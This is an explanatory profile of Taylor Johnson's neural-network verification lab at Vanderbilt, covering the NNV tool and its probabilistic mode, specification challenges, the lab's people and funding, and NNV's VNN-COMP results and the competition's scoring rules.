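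For networks too large for these methods, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. It trains a simpler stand-in for the network, measures the stand-in's error on thousands of random inputs from the range, and enlarges the computed set to allow for that error. Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, which detects objects in images, using three requirements chosen at random from a benchmark's 72. The mode reported that all three held, taking about two minutes for each.

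They set both coverage and confidence at 99.9 per cent. Coverage is the chance that a new input, drawn at random in the same way as the samples, gives an output inside the computed set. Confidence is the chance that the samples drawn produce a set with the promised coverage, since an unlucky draw may not. With 9,230 samples, that chance is at least 99.9 per cent.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof about every input. Out of a million new inputs, about 1,000 could give outputs outside the set, and some of those could be unsafe. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn at random in the same way, so it does not protect against an attacker who searches for the rare failures.

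Tumlin and colleagues describe their tests as demonstrations of feasibility rather than full studies of scale, and they acknowledge that specialised tools may outperform NNV on particular benchmarks. NNV3 can account for rounded weights but not for the integer arithmetic that many small devices use. It does not yet support attention, the operation at the core of language models, or networks that produce their output piece by piece, as language models do. Work on transformers, which are built around attention, has begun.

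### Johnson's views on what verification can do

In a February 2024 talk to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group on dependable computing, Johnson pointed out that aircraft, cars and medical devices must already meet strict software standards, but that "no one fully knows what to do for machine learning components yet". He based this on conversations with manufacturers and regulators. He advised analysing as much as possible before deployment and continuing to monitor the machine in use, for instance with the real-time reachability he had helped develop. He called such monitoring essential, so he does not claim that a proof about a network is enough to make the whole machine safe.

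In his June talk, *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers*, Johnson (2024) answered the common objection that verification cannot keep up with the size of modern networks. He said that the size of network that tools can handle had grown about tenfold a year since around 2017 and had reached hundreds of millions of neurons. But he added that difficulty also depends on the requirement and on how wide a range of inputs it covers. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor measure of progress. One of his examples was VGG16, an image network with more than 100 million weights, for which the inputs were a single picture plus at most 0.00000002 times one fixed pattern of noise. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons each, but their requirements cover a broad range of flight situations, and NNV3's exact method still ran out of time on nearly half the cases.

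Johnson also put some of the responsibility on network designers. He warned that newcomers who apply the tools blindly often fail, and advised them to use mostly ReLU, keep sequences of ReLU layers short and work with verification researchers. That may be practical for a new aircraft controller, but it does not help someone who has to check an existing network.

The other main objection is that somebody has to write the specification. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wrote one for it. But nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change its label. Such a proof does not show that the original label was right.

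Johnson accepts this objection. In June 2024 he called specification the major open challenge in the field and said that each application would need its own approach. For example, his malware study turned programs into images and proved that small changes to the pixels would not alter a network's classification, but many of the changed images do not correspond to a program that could run. His group was working on changes that would keep the program working. He considers a network that estimates a machine part's remaining life an easier case, because an engineer can require the estimate to fall over time. For medical imaging, *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) claimed only that formal methods "may help improve trust".

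In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and nine co-authors, including Johnson, criticised VNN-LIB, the standard format for writing requirements, because it has no formally defined meaning. It is also long-winded. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. NNV accepts this format, so the criticism also applies to Johnson's own tool.

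They also described two gaps between a proof and the system it describes. One arises when numbers represent things in the world. If 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", tools usually check everything in between, including meaningless values such as 0.97. The other arises because most tools use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while computers round numbers. Other researchers have found inputs for which the running program breaks a requirement that a tool had proved.

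Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer a single language for the network, its training and its requirements, but consider well-defined connections between existing tools more realistic in the short term. They listed five features that a good solution needs, including a precise meaning for every requirement and proofs that a separate program can check, but no existing tool had all five.

In *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* (September 2025), Johnson promised a critical look at where the field is and is not useful, but the abstract does not give his answer. His *Neural Network Verification for Formally Verifying Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (December 2025) described extending verification to systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

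None of these slides, abstracts and papers gives Johnson's views on AI legislation or on wider risks from advanced AI. The only regulation they discuss is safety standards for particular industries.

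## The VeriVITAL laboratory: people, funding and competitions

In October 2025, VeriVITAL had three postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students besides Johnson. It works from the building of ICONS, Johnson's research institute at Vanderbilt.

Two of the postdocs, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Tianshu Bao, had earned their doctorates in the laboratory. The third, Navid Hashemi, arrived in spring 2025 and was lead author of the research behind NNV's probabilistic mode. Johnson gave the students' dissertation topics in his curriculum vitae:

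- Serena Serbinowska: hyperproperties, which are requirements that compare several runs of a system instead of judging each run separately.
- Preston Robinette: networks that hide messages or watermarks in images.
- Samuel Sasaki: checking machine-learning systems while they run.
- Anne Tumlin: fairness in networks that work on graphs (co-advised with Tyler Derr).
- Thuy Dung (Judy) Nguyen: protecting networks that many computers train together without pooling their data (co-advised with Kevin Leach).

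Sasaki, Tumlin, Ben Wooding and Johnson entered the laboratory's tools in the July 2026 competition. Wooding was not on the October 2025 list, so he probably joined later.

By then ten students had completed doctorates under Johnson. Hoang-Dung Tran, who finished in 2020, was lead author of the star-set paper and the first NNV paper. He won an IEEE committee's outstanding dissertation award in 2021 and became an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. In 2022 he and Johnson began a project to prepare NNV for industrial use. Weiming Xiang, a postdoc from 2015 to 2019, worked on systems that switch between modes and then led the group's first neural network papers. He left for a faculty post at Augusta University.

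Luan Viet Nguyen finished at Arlington in 2018 with a dissertation on specifications for cyber-physical systems. After postdoctoral posts at Pennsylvania and Notre Dame, he joined the University of Dayton, where he was an assistant professor in October 2025. Manzanas Lopez wrote his 2022 dissertation on learning and verifying systems with neural network components, and stayed on as a postdoc. He was on the NNV competition team in 2025 but not in 2026. Among the graduates who went into industry, Xiaodong Yang joined Visa Research and Shafiul Chowdhury joined Facebook.

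### Where the money comes from

Johnson reports about $34.45 million in research funding since 2013. He was a co-investigator on $29.95 million of it and a principal investigator on about $4.5 million, including about $2.5 million in grants he held alone. Three shared awards make up 80 per cent of the total.

| Award | Funder | Amount | Dates | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Security Lablet | Department of Defense | $14.75 million | 2017–2022 | Xenofon Koutsoukos |
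| Assurance-Based Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | $7.2 million | 2018–2023 | Gabor Karsai |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems | DARPA | $5.673 million | 2023–2027 | Karsai |

Koutsoukos, Karsai and Janos Sztipanovits, all at Vanderbilt, worked on all three. The security project had 17 investigators at four universities, including a psychologist and a political scientist. Johnson does not state how much of the shared money went to his laboratory, so the $34.45 million is a poor estimate of its budget. Some of the first DARPA award supported NNV, according to Verivital Labs' *NNV Design Studio*.

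The individual grants add up to Johnson's total only if they include $240,000 from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium. Vanderbilt declined that award over intellectual property concerns. Without it, the grants he held alone come to about $2.2 million.

American defence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), provided about 92 per cent of the total, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) provided 7 per cent. Grants from individual companies came to only $36,000. Without the three large awards, the defence share falls to 58 per cent and the NSF share rises to 36 per cent.

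Johnson and Leach received a smaller grant of $750,000 from the NSA to improve malware classifiers. Johnson, Ipek Oguz and Meiyi Ma received the same amount from the NSF to verify neural networks used in medical imaging. At Arlington, Johnson worked with Ali Davoudi on power converters and small electrical grids.

Christoph Csallner, also at Arlington, worked with Johnson to find bugs in Simulink, the MathWorks program that many engineers use to design control systems. One of their methods changes a model in ways that should not affect its output for a given input, then runs both versions. If the outputs differ, Simulink probably has a bug. Such bugs matter for verification because a proof about a model may not apply to the program that Simulink generates from it.

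In October 2025 Johnson listed four grants as active, but two had already passed their end dates. The malware grant was due to end in September 2026. Unless the funders extended these grants or he has won new awards since, his only current grant is the DARPA neurosymbolic grant, which runs until the end of February 2027.

### Three early-career awards

In 2015 Johnson won an NSF Research Initiation Initiative award, which helps new faculty start their research. It provided $174,634 over two years for work on upgrading cyber-physical systems safely, the problem that motivated his specification-mismatch tool, Hynger.

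In February 2016 Johnson won a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, worth $357,564 over three years. The grant was due to start in August, the month he left Arlington for Vanderbilt. Two of his NSF grants moved with him, but contractual problems forced him to compete for the Air Force award again. He won in October 2017 and received $437,469 for a project with nearly the same title. Johnson dates the first grant to 2016–2017 on his homepage, so it probably ended early, but his funding total includes the full amount.

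### Rules with a network inside

The current DARPA grant is for neurosymbolic systems, which mix networks with explicit rules, such as a behaviour tree in which a network supplies some of the answers. The laboratory has been developing BehaVerify, its tool for verifying behaviour trees, since 2020, before the grant began. In May 2025 Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez, Nguyen and Johnson extended this work in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees and Their Verification*.

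Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor repeatedly runs through this simple tree:

1. If the battery is low, drive forward to the charger.
2. Otherwise, if the network reports that the path is clear, drive forward to the destination.
3. Otherwise, wait.

The network takes a distance sensor's reading and outputs "clear" or "blocked". A tool such as NNV might prove that the network never outputs "clear" when there is an obstacle within a metre, but that would not make the robot safe.

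The battery can be low or not, the path can be clear or blocked, and the network can give either report, which makes eight combinations. The proof about the network rules out the two in which it reports a blocked path as clear. In one of the remaining six, the battery is low, the path is blocked and the network correctly reports "blocked", but the robot drives into the obstacle because the first rule doesn't use the network's report. Moving the path check ahead of both driving rules fixes this. Checking all the combinations is easy here, but a tree with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million.

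The corrected tree is safe, but the robot may never arrive. A network that always reported "blocked" would satisfy the safety requirement and leave the robot waiting forever. Eventual arrival is a liveness requirement, meaning a requirement that something good eventually happens, and it needs a separate proof. That proof would also have to assume that obstacles eventually move. Johnson gave talks in 2024 on verifying both kinds of requirement in behaviour trees that contain networks.

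The group presented two other papers at the same conference in 2025. In one, Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson combined networks with automata and compared the result with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the other, Johnson, Koutsoukos and others applied real-time reachability to a robot that learns to navigate.

### From ARCH-COMP to VNN-COMP

Researchers who publish a verification tool usually choose the examples they test it on, which makes tools hard to compare. Johnson helped start two competitions that test tools on the same problems. The first was a category for neural networks that control a machine, added to ARCH-COMP, an existing friendly competition for hybrid-systems tools. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, by Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, describes the category's 2019 results.

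A year later Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose not to rank the tools, because the problems were too varied and the teams had no shared hardware. In 2025 teams ran five tools, including NNV, on 12 sets of problems.

VNN-COMP, the second competition, tests networks on their own. Johnson and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the first edition in 2020. It was advertised as a friendly event without rankings, and participants ran their own tools and reported the results. Bak, Liu and Johnson organised the 2021 edition and described its stricter format in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Twelve teams used standard files for networks and requirements, and the organisers ran every tool on rented cloud computers.

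The competition now takes place at the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which Johnson also co-founded. SAIV held its third edition in Lisbon in July 2026, alongside a larger conference on computer-aided verification. Teams can publish short peer-reviewed papers about their tools in SAIV's proceedings.

### How VNN-COMP scores a tool

Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the requirement or finding a violation, gets nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark (a set of related problems), the best tool scores 100 and the others score proportionally less.

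For example, a tool that solves 30 problems correctly earns 300 points. If the best tool has 500, the first tool scores 60 for that benchmark. Two wrong answers would reduce its score to zero. A tool gets no extra points for speed, as long as it finishes in time.

The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the requirement, and the organisers check that input by running the network on it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input. Some benchmarks reduce this risk by using problems with known answers or deliberately hidden violations.

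The participants vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track if they get at least one vote.

### NNV's results in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools, after an eighth team withdrew. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives regular-track scores for selected tools.

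| Tool | Main institution | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | Not entered | 2,278.6 (2nd) |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 796.4 (5th) | 1,149.5 (5th) |
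| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 987.2 (4th) | 1,055.5 (6th) |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Not entered | 984.5 (8th) |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 740.3 (6th) | 489.3 (11th) |

NNV earned about half the available score in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it found only 354 violations, against 1,082 for α,β-CROWN. NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page describes a search that tries only 100 random inputs, whereas several rivals use the network's gradients to move towards an input that breaks the requirement. In 2026 NNV found 963 violations against the winner's 1,182, although the benchmarks had changed.

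NNV's larger weakness in 2026 was in proving that requirements held. It reported that 1,028 did, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN calculates simple upper and lower limits on a network's outputs, which graphics processors can do very quickly. If the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates them. NNV's star-set methods carry more detailed sets through the network and run only on ordinary processors, which probably explains much of the gap.

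NNV uses the graphics processor only in its probabilistic mode, which does not give a full proof. The published scores do not show how many of NNV's answers came from that mode.

NNV's fifth place in 2025 also depended on how the organisers treated rounding. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so an input may break a requirement on one computer and not on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results strictly for the official ranking, and again with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and NNV fell to sixth, behind nnenum.

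The organisers changed this rule in 2026. A tool now earns full points for a violation that depends on a small rounding tolerance, but the violation cannot count against another tool's proof. NNV had no recorded wrong answers that year. The competition also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the format Johnson and his co-authors had criticised in 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and can express requirements that involve several networks.

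The laboratory's second entry, n2v, is a Python successor to NNV that does not need a MATLAB licence. It found more violations (1,045) than NNV but proved fewer requirements (632).

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Johnson's longtime collaborator Stanley Bak created it with Doug Wehbe in two months, using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It scored almost twice as much as NNV, which Johnson's group had been developing since 2018, and had no recorded wrong answers. However, the competition leaves out some of what NNV does, such as following a controlled machine over time.

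### Organisers who also compete

Johnson has been both an organiser of VNN-COMP and a competitor in it since at least 2021, when he and Neelanjana Pal entered NNV. Holding both roles is normal there. The 2026 competition report has nine authors, six of whom belonged to teams that entered tools, though none was on the winning team.

The published 2026 rules contain no special provision for organisers' own tools, which are subject to the same safeguards as everyone else's. Tools run on cloud computers of equal cost, the organisers check reported violations by running the network, and anyone can download the results and scoring scripts. Brix, Bak and colleagues noted in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that participants that year had to finalise their tools' settings before the final test problems became public. These measures make it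 hard to favour a tool during scoring, but organisers who compete still help to write the rules and can vote on the benchmarks.

Some sponsors also have an interest in the tools. CEA-List, which develops PyRAT, helped pay for the computing in 2025. MathWorks helped pay in both years, and it sells MATLAB, which NNV and CORA require.
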